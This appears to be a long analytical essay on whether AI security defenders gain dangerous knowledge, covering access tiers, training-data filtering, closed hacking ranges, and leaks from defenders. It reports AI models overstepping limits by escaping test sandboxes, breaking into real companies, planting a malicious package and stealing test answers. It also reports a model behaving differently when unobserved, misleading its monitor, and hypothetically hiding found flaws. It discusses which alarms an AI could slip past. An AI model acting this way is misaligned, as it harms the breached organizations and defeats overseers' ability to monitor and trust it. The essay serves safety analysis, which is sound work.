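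An AI agent working alone would have more trouble than the students, who could reword a request or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that a refusal partway through a job could leave a system exposed while the agent reports that it has finished. Refusals can therefore make an AI a worse defender without reducing its knowledge.

### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, its staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first gave the records to leading commercial models. The records were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on the company's own computers.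 With its help, they took hours rather than the days they would have expected to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruders had touched and separate the real damage from decoys.

Anyone who investigates an intrusion has to handle attack material, because the evidence is a record of what the intruder did. But understanding a past attack is easier than devising one. GLM-5.2 had records of the intruders' choices and many of the results, so its task was to explain a route that somebody else had found. A detective can work out from footprints and a broken latch that a burglar came in through the skylight, even if she could never have got onto the roof herself. Skill at attacking helps an investigator mainly where the records have gaps.

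The incident also can't show how much attack skill the job needed, because nobody gave the same records to a model that was bad at attacking. The commercial models failed because of a rule, and they may well have been better at attacking than the model that replaced them.

Handling attack material can still make an AI more dangerous. A full record of a successful intrusion, somewhat like the ready-made tools script kiddies use, could let someone repeat steps they couldn't have invented. Hugging Face closed the flaws and replaced the credentials, so the record soon became much less useful for attacking Hugging Face, but it might still be of some use against another company that processes datasets in the same way. An AI that investigates an intrusion therefore gains knowledge of weak points, at least for a while, even if it started with little attack skill.

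Hugging Face doesn't regard its experience as an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house, as it did for Hugging Face. But a hospital that followed the advice would lose whatever monitoring a commercial provider does and would have to do its own.

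### Access tiers

A provider can check a hospital's claim to be authorized much more easily in an application than in the middle of a conversation. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access for defenders whom the company has vetted. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards for common defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malicious software and responding to intrusions. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits, and adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security. By late November, what each tier provided depended on the model, according to OpenAI:

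| Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A hospital with only Blue access therefore gets the newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same safeguards as everyone else. Only organizations can apply for Red, and the looser safeguards are off by default.

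OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or linking several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under ordinary access and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 95.0%. The two models differ much less in skill. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber when both had the standard 300 turns, and its lead narrowed when they had 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on the easier ExploitGym. A hospital that chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it refuses almost all advanced attack requests would still have an AI that was very good at writing exploits.

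SecurityBrief UK describes an earlier special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as trained to be more permissive on security requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for attack skill as well, including finding unknown flaws. The upper tier now gives trusted defenders somewhat more ability to attack and more permission to do so.

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for security and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. When Anthropic introduced the arrangement in June, it described Fable's safeguards as classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop Fable from responding. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on attack tasks,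 although those tests did not include attempts to get around the classifiers.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block penetration testing and exploit writing, but blocked about 60% fewer security requests in early tests than the previous version's did. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as strong. If so, a good part of the earlier blocking was unnecessary, much as it was in the student competition.

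Anthropic also has tiers for vetted defenders. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Customers on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the program, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The model uses its attack skill on the customer's code, but the product limits what the customer can do with that skill.

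All these arrangements restrict the use of knowledge without removing the knowledge itself. At the June launch, Anthropic expected Fable to be about as well aligned as Mythos, because they are the same model. By the same reasoning, if Mythos had hidden aims, Fable would probably have them too, along with the same attack skill.

Unlike trained refusals, classifiers are outside the model, so a misaligned Fable couldn't switch them off by deciding to ignore them. But Anthropic designed them to catch misuse by customers, and an AI that runs a hospital's network could do serious harm with actions that look like routine administration. Vetted defenders who use Mythos for security work also lack much of this protection, and their AI is likely to learn the most about real systems.

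OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to keep security work away from the open internet and sensitive live systems, to specify which systems the AI may touch, and to have risky actions reviewed before they happen. These precautions limit the AI's actions more than its knowledge. A hospital that wants the AI to respond to intruders on its live network can't follow all of them.

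### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data would help against a misaligned AI if it worked. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for biology by filtering out documents about dangerous topics and training language models from scratch on the remaining text. An automatic search flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a classifier decided which of those to leave out. The resulting models knew much less about the dangerous topics and were about as good as unfiltered models at unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training. It usually takes much less effort to remove safeguards that developers add after training.

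The filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for instance through a search tool. A hospital's AI receives flaw reports, malicious files and records of intrusions as part of its job, so it would regain some of the knowledge that filtering had removed. Filtering also can't remove knowledge of the hospital's own layout, its open flaws or the gaps in its alarms, because a model learns those at the hospital rather than from its training data.

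Attack skill is harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of dangerous biology. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) objects to filtering on the grounds that many attacks don't depend on memorized exploits. An AI can work them out by reasoning about how a system behaves, even for obscure software that never appeared in its training data. Mythos Preview is good evidence for this, since Anthropic did not explicitly train it to attack.

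Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of experimental results, which a model can't easily deduce if it has never read them. In software, a model that can predict how a program will handle an unusual input already has much of what it needs to find flaws, and it can check its prediction by running the program. A filter that removed this ability would also remove the model's ability to repair the program.

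Filtering may become less effective in biology too if general reasoning can increasingly replace specific facts there. Anthropic reports that its strongest models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell better than specialized protein models did, although it had not trained them for the task. This was a single test on a virus used in gene therapy.

Filtering is more promising for narrow jobs. An AI that checks whether every laptop has the latest update doesn't need to read code, so a developer could leave programming out of its training. An ordinary program could do most of that job, though, so the hospital would gain little by using an AI.

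### Hacking agents in closed ranges

Dividing the work between AIs would avoid having to remove attack skill from all of them. Zhuo and colleagues propose one such division. They first argue that tailoring an attack to a particular system used to take scarce experts, so criminals either concentrated on a few valuable targets or tried the same generic attack on everyone. Small organizations could assume that nobody would bother to study them.

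AI changes this by making each attempt cheap. Suppose an attack designed for one small clinic would earn a criminal $10,000 if it worked. If the expert labor costs $20,000, the attack loses money even when it succeeds. If an AI agent can make the attempt for $20, the criminal profits on average as long as more than one attempt in 500 succeeds.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that safeguards on AI models won't prevent this, because criminals can use open-weight models and train away their refusals. They conclude that defenders need AI agents that attack, to predict which flaws criminals will use and how. They want developers to build tests that cover every stage of an attack and to train agents on practice networks, where the agents can learn from whether an exploit works.

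To keep these agents from causing harm, Zhuo and colleagues would confine them to isolated ranges that closely copy real systems. Each agent's measured skill would determine where it could operate, and the range would keep records of its actions that nobody could secretly alter. When an agent found and confirmed a flaw, developers would turn its work into suggested patches and regression tests, which check that an old fault has not come back. They would also use the attacking agents to train or supervise "defensive-only" agents that detect attacks, find the causes of flaws and repair them, and only these defensive agents would leave the range.

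They answer several objections. One is that criminals might be slow to adopt AI because it is unreliable, but criminals have often adopted imperfect tools once these became cheap enough. Another is that AI progress might stall, but they consider it risky to plan on that. These answers have held up well since February 2026, given the AI-assisted attacks the NCSC has reported. OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6-Cyber is also close to what they recommended, although its approved customers can use the model outside any closed range.

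The inference from cheap attacks to a need for hacking agents is weaker. Cheap retries help a criminal only if some attempts succeed, and even a thousand fake login pages can't get a secret out of a nurse's passkey. Zhuo and colleagues deliberately leave most defenses of this kind out of their discussion and compare ways of using and restricting AI. Their argument supports having skilled attackers somewhere on the defenders' side, particularly for old systems full of unknown flaws, but it doesn't show that every organization needs its own.

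Their plan depends on premise 2 being false. If a defensive-only agent can do its job well, most defenders don't need to know how to hack, contrary to the paper's title.

It is less clear whether such an agent can exist, and their criticism of filtering gives a reason for doubt. They think a model that has never seen an exploit can still work out new attacks from general skill at reasoning and writing code. An agent needs the same skill to find the cause of a flaw and repair it, and training it only on defensive examples would not remove that skill. They also argue that once attackers have a model, they can easily remove its refusals. "Defensive-only" might therefore describe the agent's job more accurately than its abilities.

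A specialized model could avoid part of this difficulty. Zhuo and colleagues cite VulnLLM-R, which was built to detect flaws and did so better than general reasoning models. A model trained so narrowly might be poor at the rest of an attack, such as moving through a network unnoticed, but a more skilled attacker could still use the flaws it found.

The agent in the range would need the strongest alignment of all. If the range is a faithful replica of a hospital, the agent learns the hospital's layout and weak points while practicing its attacks. Isolation denies the agent access to the real hospital, but isolation can fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an OpenAI security test that was supposed to be isolated.

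### Repairs that reveal flaws

A repair agent has to know something about the weak points it is repairing. For example, the regression tests in Zhuo and colleagues' plan check that a flaw has not returned, and such a test normally has to include an input that would trigger the flaw. An agent that receives the test therefore also receives a demonstration of the flaw that works on any unpatched copy of the software. Turning that demonstration into an attack can take much more skill, although the agents in BountyBench often needed only a description of the flaw to produce an attack.

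Withholding the description and supplying only the finished patch would help less than it seems to, as Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Many flaws arise because a program fails to check its input, and the patch adds the missing check. Suppose a program for viewing X-rays crashes when a file specifies an impossibly large image width, and the patched version rejects any width above a certain limit. Somebody who compares the two versions can see the new check and guess that a file that fails it will make the old version malfunction.

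Brumley and colleagues automated this reasoning. Their software compared the old and new versions of a program, found the added checks and calculated inputs that would fail them. Within minutes, it produced working exploits for five Microsoft programs from Microsoft's patches. They counted any input that made the program do something unsafe as an exploit, so not all of these would have given an attacker control of a computer. They warned that the method would not work on every patch, but it needed no description of the flaw, and current models have far more general skill than that software did. Mythos Preview also had the patches when it wrote its exploits for ExploitBench.

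What a repair agent learns remains dangerous only until everybody has installed the patch. If an agent repairs r flaws a day, and a patch takes an average of T days to reach the systems that need it, then in the long run the average number of flaws that the agent has repaired but that are still open somewhere is

N = r × T.

If an agent repaired two flaws a day in software that all users updated within a day, it would know of about two flaws at any time that some users had not yet patched. At the same rate in hospital equipment, where critical updates take an average of 491 days to arrive, it would know of about 980.

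Giving the agent one report at a time would reduce this number without slowing the repairs, but only if the agent started each job with no memory of the others and couldn't leave itself notes or look up its earlier work. The agent might repair some flaws less well, since several of them can share a cause that is visible only to someone who sees them together. An owner could have a person look for shared causes, or give groups of related flaws to a more closely supervised agent.

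A hospital's own AI could know even less, like the technician who installed the Windows patch in 2017. If the AI only schedules the manufacturer's updates to a scanner, a separate program can deliver them so that the AI never sees the old or the new code. The AI is still a useful defender even though real knowledge is withheld from it, so premise 2 is false for this task.

The arrangement works because many hospitals have the same scanner and one outside team can repair the software for all of them. It doesn't work for a hospital's own mistakes, such as a password in a shared folder or a forgotten connection between the mail server and the admin server. No manufacturer can find those, and they are the sort of weakness that red teams keep finding. The hospital could have a person or a separate AI look for them, but either would have to learn how its systems connect and where they are vulnerable,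 which is most of what an intruder would want to know.

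## What a defender's knowledge adds to the danger of a misaligned AI

According to Premise 3, an attacker's understanding is a large part of what a misaligned AI would need to do serious harm. But a hospital choosing a job for such an AI needs to know how much more harm it could do in security work than in another job. If it could do nearly as much harm while writing the hospital's appointment software, keeping it away from security would achieve little.

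### The same model in two jobs

Suppose a hospital uses two copies of the same model, one to write its appointment software and the other to defend its network. Both copies have the same aims, which the hospital can't check.

| Part of an attacker's understanding | What programming provides | What the defensive job adds | How long the addition lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack skill | All the skill the model already has | Little, unless the developer trains it further for security | Indefinitely |
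| System map | The appointment software and whatever connects to it | The rest of the network | Months or years |
| Weak-point knowledge | Flaws in the code it works on | Open flaws in every department | Until someone repairs each flaw |
| Adversary model | Public information | Paid reports on likely attackers | Until the attackers change their habits |
| Coverage knowledge | Very little | Which alarms exist and which ones the staff dismiss | Until someone changes the alarms or the routine |

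Of the things a defensive job adds to the danger of a misaligned AI, attack skill is the smallest. Mythos Preview became good at writing exploits without being trained specifically to do so, so a copy that only wrote appointment software would be just as able to write them.

The copy that writes the appointment software could also deliberately add a flaw to it. It would know where the flaw was without a list, and it might be the only one that knew the flaw existed. A defender that only reads reports and recommends repairs can't add flaws, though it knows about many more of them.

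Knowing what the monitoring will catch or miss is probably the most important addition. A capable model can find many flaws by reading code, but it can't work out through skill alone which alerts the night staff ignore. An outsider has to learn this by trying things, and any attempt may expose them, while a defender can read it in the logs. This knowledge would be especially useful to a misaligned AI if some of the alarms are designed to detect misbehavior by AI agents. OpenAI's strongest models already test their own containment as part of the company's precautions.

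A defender usually has administrator accounts as well as this knowledge, and people can easily blame the knowledge for harm that the accounts make possible. A programming copy given the security team's files but no new accounts would know which server nobody watches but might have no way to reach it. Another programming copy given the administrator accounts but none of the files could shut down the drug-order system within minutes, although it might set off an alarm on the way.

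Access, then, matters much more than knowledge for sudden, open damage. Knowledge matters more when the harm takes weeks and depends on nobody noticing. Knowledge is also easier to pass on than access, so the copy with only the files could do serious harm by getting them to a criminal, who might already have access to the system.

Researchers could measure both effects on a replica of the hospital. They would tell copies of one model to act as a misaligned AI, give some the files, some the accounts and some both, and record how far each got before anyone noticed. If the files made little difference to the copies that had accounts, the hospital should worry mainly about permissions. Existing experiments cover only parts of this comparison. BountyBench and the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that extra information helps an attacker, but neither compared its effect with that of having an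 account.

### The stock of open weaknesses

Knowledge of weak points is the easiest part to count. Suppose the hospital's AI finds 50 weaknesses a week and each takes 12 weeks to repair. It knows of 50 open weaknesses after one week and 600 after 12. From then on, the staff repair 50 each week while the AI finds another 50, so the total stays at about 600. This is the earlier formula N = r × T, with r = 50 per week and T = 12 weeks.

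If the staff cut the repair time to six weeks, the stock falls to 300. Finding only 25 weaknesses a week would also halve the stock, but it would leave the others for criminals to find.

A few slow repairs can account for most of the stock. Suppose 45 of each week's 50 weaknesses take four weeks to repair and the other five, in old equipment, take 84 weeks. The average is still 12 weeks and the stock is still 600, but 420 of the 600 are now in the old equipment. A misaligned AI that was willing to wait could rely on those. The hospital would therefore reduce the danger more by isolating a few old machines than by installing routine updates a little faster.

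Halving the stock may also help less than it seems to, because an attacker may need only one good weakness. If each weakness has an independent 1% chance of giving access to the patient records, a stock of 600 has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one that does. A stock of 300 still has a 95% chance, and the chance falls below half only when the stock is under 70.

The formula also assumes that repairs keep up with discoveries and that the AI reports everything it finds. If the staff could repair only 40 weaknesses a week, the stock of unrepaired weaknesses would grow by ten every week. If the AI kept back one weakness a week, after a year it would know of 52 that the staff could not repair, however fast they worked, because they had never been told about them. A second, independent tester might find some of these.

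When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched. They had been testing the model for only about a month, so this figure is weak evidence that repairs were very slow. If each repair took 12 weeks, all of the flaws would still have been open. Many were also unpatched because Anthropic had not yet reported them to the maintainers. It was checking its findings first, and it had professional testers confirm the most serious ones so as not to swamp the maintainers with reports.

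By 2 November, 4,458 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported were still open. If Anthropic had reported them at a steady rate over the 30 weeks since April, this would imply a repair time of about 26 weeks. The true time may be shorter if most of the reports were recent. These flaws are in software that many organizations use, so together they are more dangerous than 4,458 weaknesses in one hospital would be.

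Knowledge of a flaw can also become public before the flaw is fixed everywhere. Anthropic committed to publishing the details behind certain findings within 135 days of reporting them. Once it does, its models have no information about those flaws that isn't public, though hospitals that haven't installed the patch may still be vulnerable.

Other knowledge stays useful after the repairs. An AI that has seen a hundred flaws in the hospital's software may notice that one team of programmers always forgets to check who owns a record, and so have a good idea where the next flaw will be. Repairing those flaws doesn't change the team's habits. Most repairs also leave the system map accurate and don't remove the reasons people ignore an alarm, such as a shortage of staff at night.

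A human employee who leaves takes everything she remembers with her, but what an AI learns in a job stays in its notes and records unless a developer trains a model on that work. The hospital can delete these notes and records, though the next copy would then have to learn the network from the beginning. It can't delete skill or knowledge that the model gained through training.

### Leaks from defenders

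Attackers have obtained knowledge or tools from defenders before, and the harm has varied a great deal.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing attack tools taken from the NSA. The tools it released in April 2017 included EternalBlue, which helped WannaCry spread in May and NotPetya in June. NotPetya, a destructive program that began in Ukraine, crippled companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House later estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

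The case is imperfect evidence about defensive work, because the NSA made these tools for attack. An agency concerned only with defense would have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. But the case shows that a working exploit can stay dangerous after a fix is available, since Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak.

The security company FireEye disclosed in December 2020 that hackers working for a foreign government had stolen the tools its red teams used to test customers' security. The tools came from defensive work, and FireEye said that none of them exploited previously unknown flaws. It published more than 300 countermeasures with the announcement so that other defenders could detect or block the tools, and said it had seen no sign of anyone using them. No major attack has been publicly traced to them since.

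A suspected leak from Microsoft in 2025 involved knowledge of weak points in its software. Microsoft's MAPP program gives security vendors early details of flaws so that they can prepare protections. Vendors usually get the details two weeks before the patch and must sign confidentiality agreements (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*). ProPublica reports that Chinese hackers were exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, by 7 July, a day before the first patch. The patch was incomplete, and the attacks continued. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that more than 400 organizations were compromised, including the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile.

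The timing fits a leak from the program, and Microsoft opened an investigation. But the hackers could have learned of the flaws elsewhere, since a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a contest in Berlin in May. After an earlier breach in 2012, Microsoft expelled a partner firm in Hangzhou from the program, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*.

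Windows Central reports that Microsoft cut back some Chinese firms' access in August. According to Paganini, Microsoft now gives firms in countries that make companies report vulnerabilities to the government only written descriptions, without working exploit code. This would slow down a recipient with little attack skill, but it would hinder a capable AI much less, since even the agents in BountyBench could often write an exploit from a description.

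FireEye limited the harm because it knew about the theft and could warn everyone. A hospital whose AI was misaligned would get no such warning, because the AI would already have the knowledge and there would be no theft to discover. The hospital would therefore have no particular reason to change its passwords or repair its oldest flaws first.

### Break-ins that needed no inside knowledge

An argument against premise 3 is that a misaligned AI might not need a defender's knowledge. Most of the AI models that broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026 used the basic methods Martin describes, which required no inside knowledge.

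The most detailed accounts concern Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access reached the real internet, because somebody had set up the test wrongly, and broke into real organizations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and several hundred rows of customer or business data.
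- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one through well-known weaknesses. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

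None of these models had worked for the organizations they entered. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed anything, so the models didn't need to know what the defenders' monitoring covered either. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January.

These incidents are strong evidence that an AI can do some harm without inside knowledge. They are weaker evidence about serious harm, because the models mostly didn't need any particular victim. Suppose one organization in 1,000 has a weakness that basic methods can exploit. An AI that scans 9,000 organizations will find about nine. If it needs to get into one specific organization, its chance of succeeding with those methods is 0.1%. A misaligned AI that wanted money or computing power could take the easiest victim. If it wanted to disable the system that monitors it, it would have to get past that system's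 defenses, and knowing those defenses would help it far more.

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the main exception to the pattern of basic methods. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They then used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, without access to the source code. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking and succeeded in getting them.

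This supports the counterargument in a different way, since very capable models can find hard-to-find weaknesses on their own. But it also suggests that inside knowledge could have saved the models effort and helped them avoid detection. OpenAI reports that they used substantial computing power to find a way out. Unlike the organizations in Anthropic's cases, both victims noticed. OpenAI's security team spotted the unusual activity, and Hugging Face found the intruders when its own AI system linked several warning signs. If the models had known what the two companies' alarms covered, they might have stayed hidden for longer.

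Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000, and it found several dozen problems. If that means about 40, each cost at most $500, and finding a stock of 600 from scratch would cost up to $300,000. Finding weaknesses in a hospital's network may cost more or less than this, since anyone can read OpenBSD's source code. Criminals could afford the search if the stock was worth enough to them. A misaligned AI would have to search using somebody else's computers, and the owner might notice. Having the hospital's backlog would spare the AI that expense and risk.

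The kind of misalignment also affects how useful the knowledge is. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded in September that the models had pursued their task recklessly and explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task.

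An AI that is reckless in this way doesn't try to hide, so knowing what the alarms miss would add little to the danger. The danger depends more on which accounts it holds and how close it is to fragile systems. If told to stop an intruder by any means, it might disconnect the intensive care unit. An AI with secret long-term aims would gain much more from knowing what the alarms miss. The public evidence so far is mostly about recklessness, which makes limits on access look more urgent than limits on knowledge. But an AI that hid its aims well would leave little evidence, so the known incidents don't rule out that danger.

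### When limited ability is the main protection

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk its models would pose if misaligned from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. Writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

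The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

The review is compatible with the summer's incidents, in which models broke into companies quite easily, because stealing data from a badly protected company falls far short of a catastrophe. A catastrophe would probably require an AI to sustain a much larger operation for a long time without anyone stopping it. If the models can't yet do that, a defender's knowledge could matter because it might supply part of what they lack. An agent that couldn't find a way into the drug-order system might manage it with a list of open flaws and a record of which alarms nobody checks.

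If a model's risk is rated low because its abilities are limited, the developer can't assume that the general rating also holds when the model does security work. Much depends on what the model lacks. If it makes too many mistakes in long operations, knowing a system's flaws may not help it much. Knowledge of one hospital would also contribute little to a catastrophe, but an agent that scanned every hospital in a country would have far more knowledge to use.

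A defender's knowledge changes the outcome only for attacks that an AI could carry out with it but not without it. Its value probably rises and then falls as models improve, because a weak model can't use a list of flaws and a very strong one can find the flaws itself. METR's judgment suggests that the models of July 2026 were somewhere in between, at least for the largest harms, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since. Some facts, such as a random password or who is on leave next Tuesday, would remain valuable however capable a model became, because it couldn't work them out by reasoning from outside the hospital.

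### Models of attackers and of the people who check

An argument from AI alignment theory gives a reason for more caution about the adversary model, which seemed to add little to the danger because so much of it is public. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that researchers should put more effort into AI designs that don't model people, meaning they avoid learning what people prefer, approve of or are likely to do.

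Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly that people will lose the ability to check such an AI's work independently. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system, and the planners approve the design because it looks good. A design that looks good probably is good if the AI knows about trains but nothing about planners. But if the AI also knows what planners like to see, its design may win approval without being good. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exams, which makes his mark a weaker measure of how well he knows the subject.

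Suppose that half of an AI's proposed repairs are good, and that inspectors approve all the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 91% of approved repairs are then good. If the AI learns what the inspectors look for, and 60% of its bad repairs now pass, only 62.5% of approved repairs are good, even though the inspectors are just as careful as before.

An AI that defends a hospital's systems has to model people more than most AIs do. To stop a gang that phones the help desk, it needs to know how the gang lies, whom the staff believe, what they check and when they are too busy to check it. Many of those staff also decide whether to trust the AI's own reports, so an AI that learned how criminals fool them would also have learned how to fool them itself.

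Two findings from Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 suggest that such worries are realistic. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would also have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Neither result shows that the model set out to deceive anyone, but in both cases what it wrote was a poor basis for an audit.

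Kumar and Garrabrant give three other reasons why knowledge of people can make an AI more dangerous. They think that an AI with an accurate model of people needs only a small change to become one that manipulates them, so an ordinary programming mistake could be more dangerous. Knowledge of what people care about also makes the worst outcomes possible. For instance, an AI that knew which failures would hurt patients most could do much worse than random damage if a mistake reversed its goal. And if an AI accurately represents and pursues what people value, others may be able to extract concessions from it by threatening those things.

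Kumar and Garrabrant also consider that a very detailed simulation of a person might be capable of suffering, in which case running it carelessly would be wrong in itself. Predicting someone who pursues goals might also produce a part of the AI that pursues goals of its own, although they think this adds only a little risk. When the simulated person is an attacker, a more immediate problem is that the AI needs skill at attacking to simulate them well.

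They don't regard their case as decisive, and they describe how hard human models are to avoid. People can rarely specify a useful task completely, so an AI that knows nothing about people may not understand what they want. Supervision also tends to teach an AI about its supervisors. Language models have already learned a great deal about people from human-written text before they start any job. For current models, the question is mostly how much more a job teaches them about their particular overseers.

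Defensive tasks differ greatly in how much knowledge of people they require. Repairing memory errors in an infusion pump requires hardly any knowledge of a hospital's staff, while detecting an employee who is about to steal records requires detailed knowledge of how each employee behaves. A hospital that had doubts about its AI could have it repair the pump and use another system to monitor employees. It could also have outsiders audit the AI's work, if it kept their methods secret from the AI.

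### What keeps human defenders honest

Human defenders have long had dangerous knowledge, and few misuse it. Schneier attributes this to the ethical code that comes with years of professional training, and he worries that AI gives the same ability to people without that training.

One of his readers suggests in a comment that the length of the training also matters in itself. Teachers and supervisors have years to notice a dangerous student and fail him, and someone with poor self-control is unlikely to last. On this view, training works partly by filtering people out rather than improving them. The reader adds that the filter isn't perfect, citing Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of his patients.

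Either explanation makes an AI defender look less reassuring than a human one. A model can acquire attack skill as a by-product of learning to program, without spending years among people who would object to its misuse. Developers try to teach models good values, and Anthropic found that more of this training reduced biased reasoning in its tests. But it admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of behavior as bad as that of Mythos 5. A hospital hiring a human security chief can at least ask about her character from people who have watched her work for twenty years.

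A misaligned AI could also betray many organizations at once if they all use copies of the same model. Suppose that one security chief in 10,000 would betray her employer. Among 10,000 hospitals, about one would have a disloyal chief, and the others could help it recover. Suppose instead that all 10,000 use the same model, which has a one in 10,000 chance of being misaligned. The expected number of betrayed hospitals is still one, but probably either none would be betrayed or all would be, at the same time. Using models from several developers would spread the risk, though models that learned from similar text by similar methods might still share the same faults.
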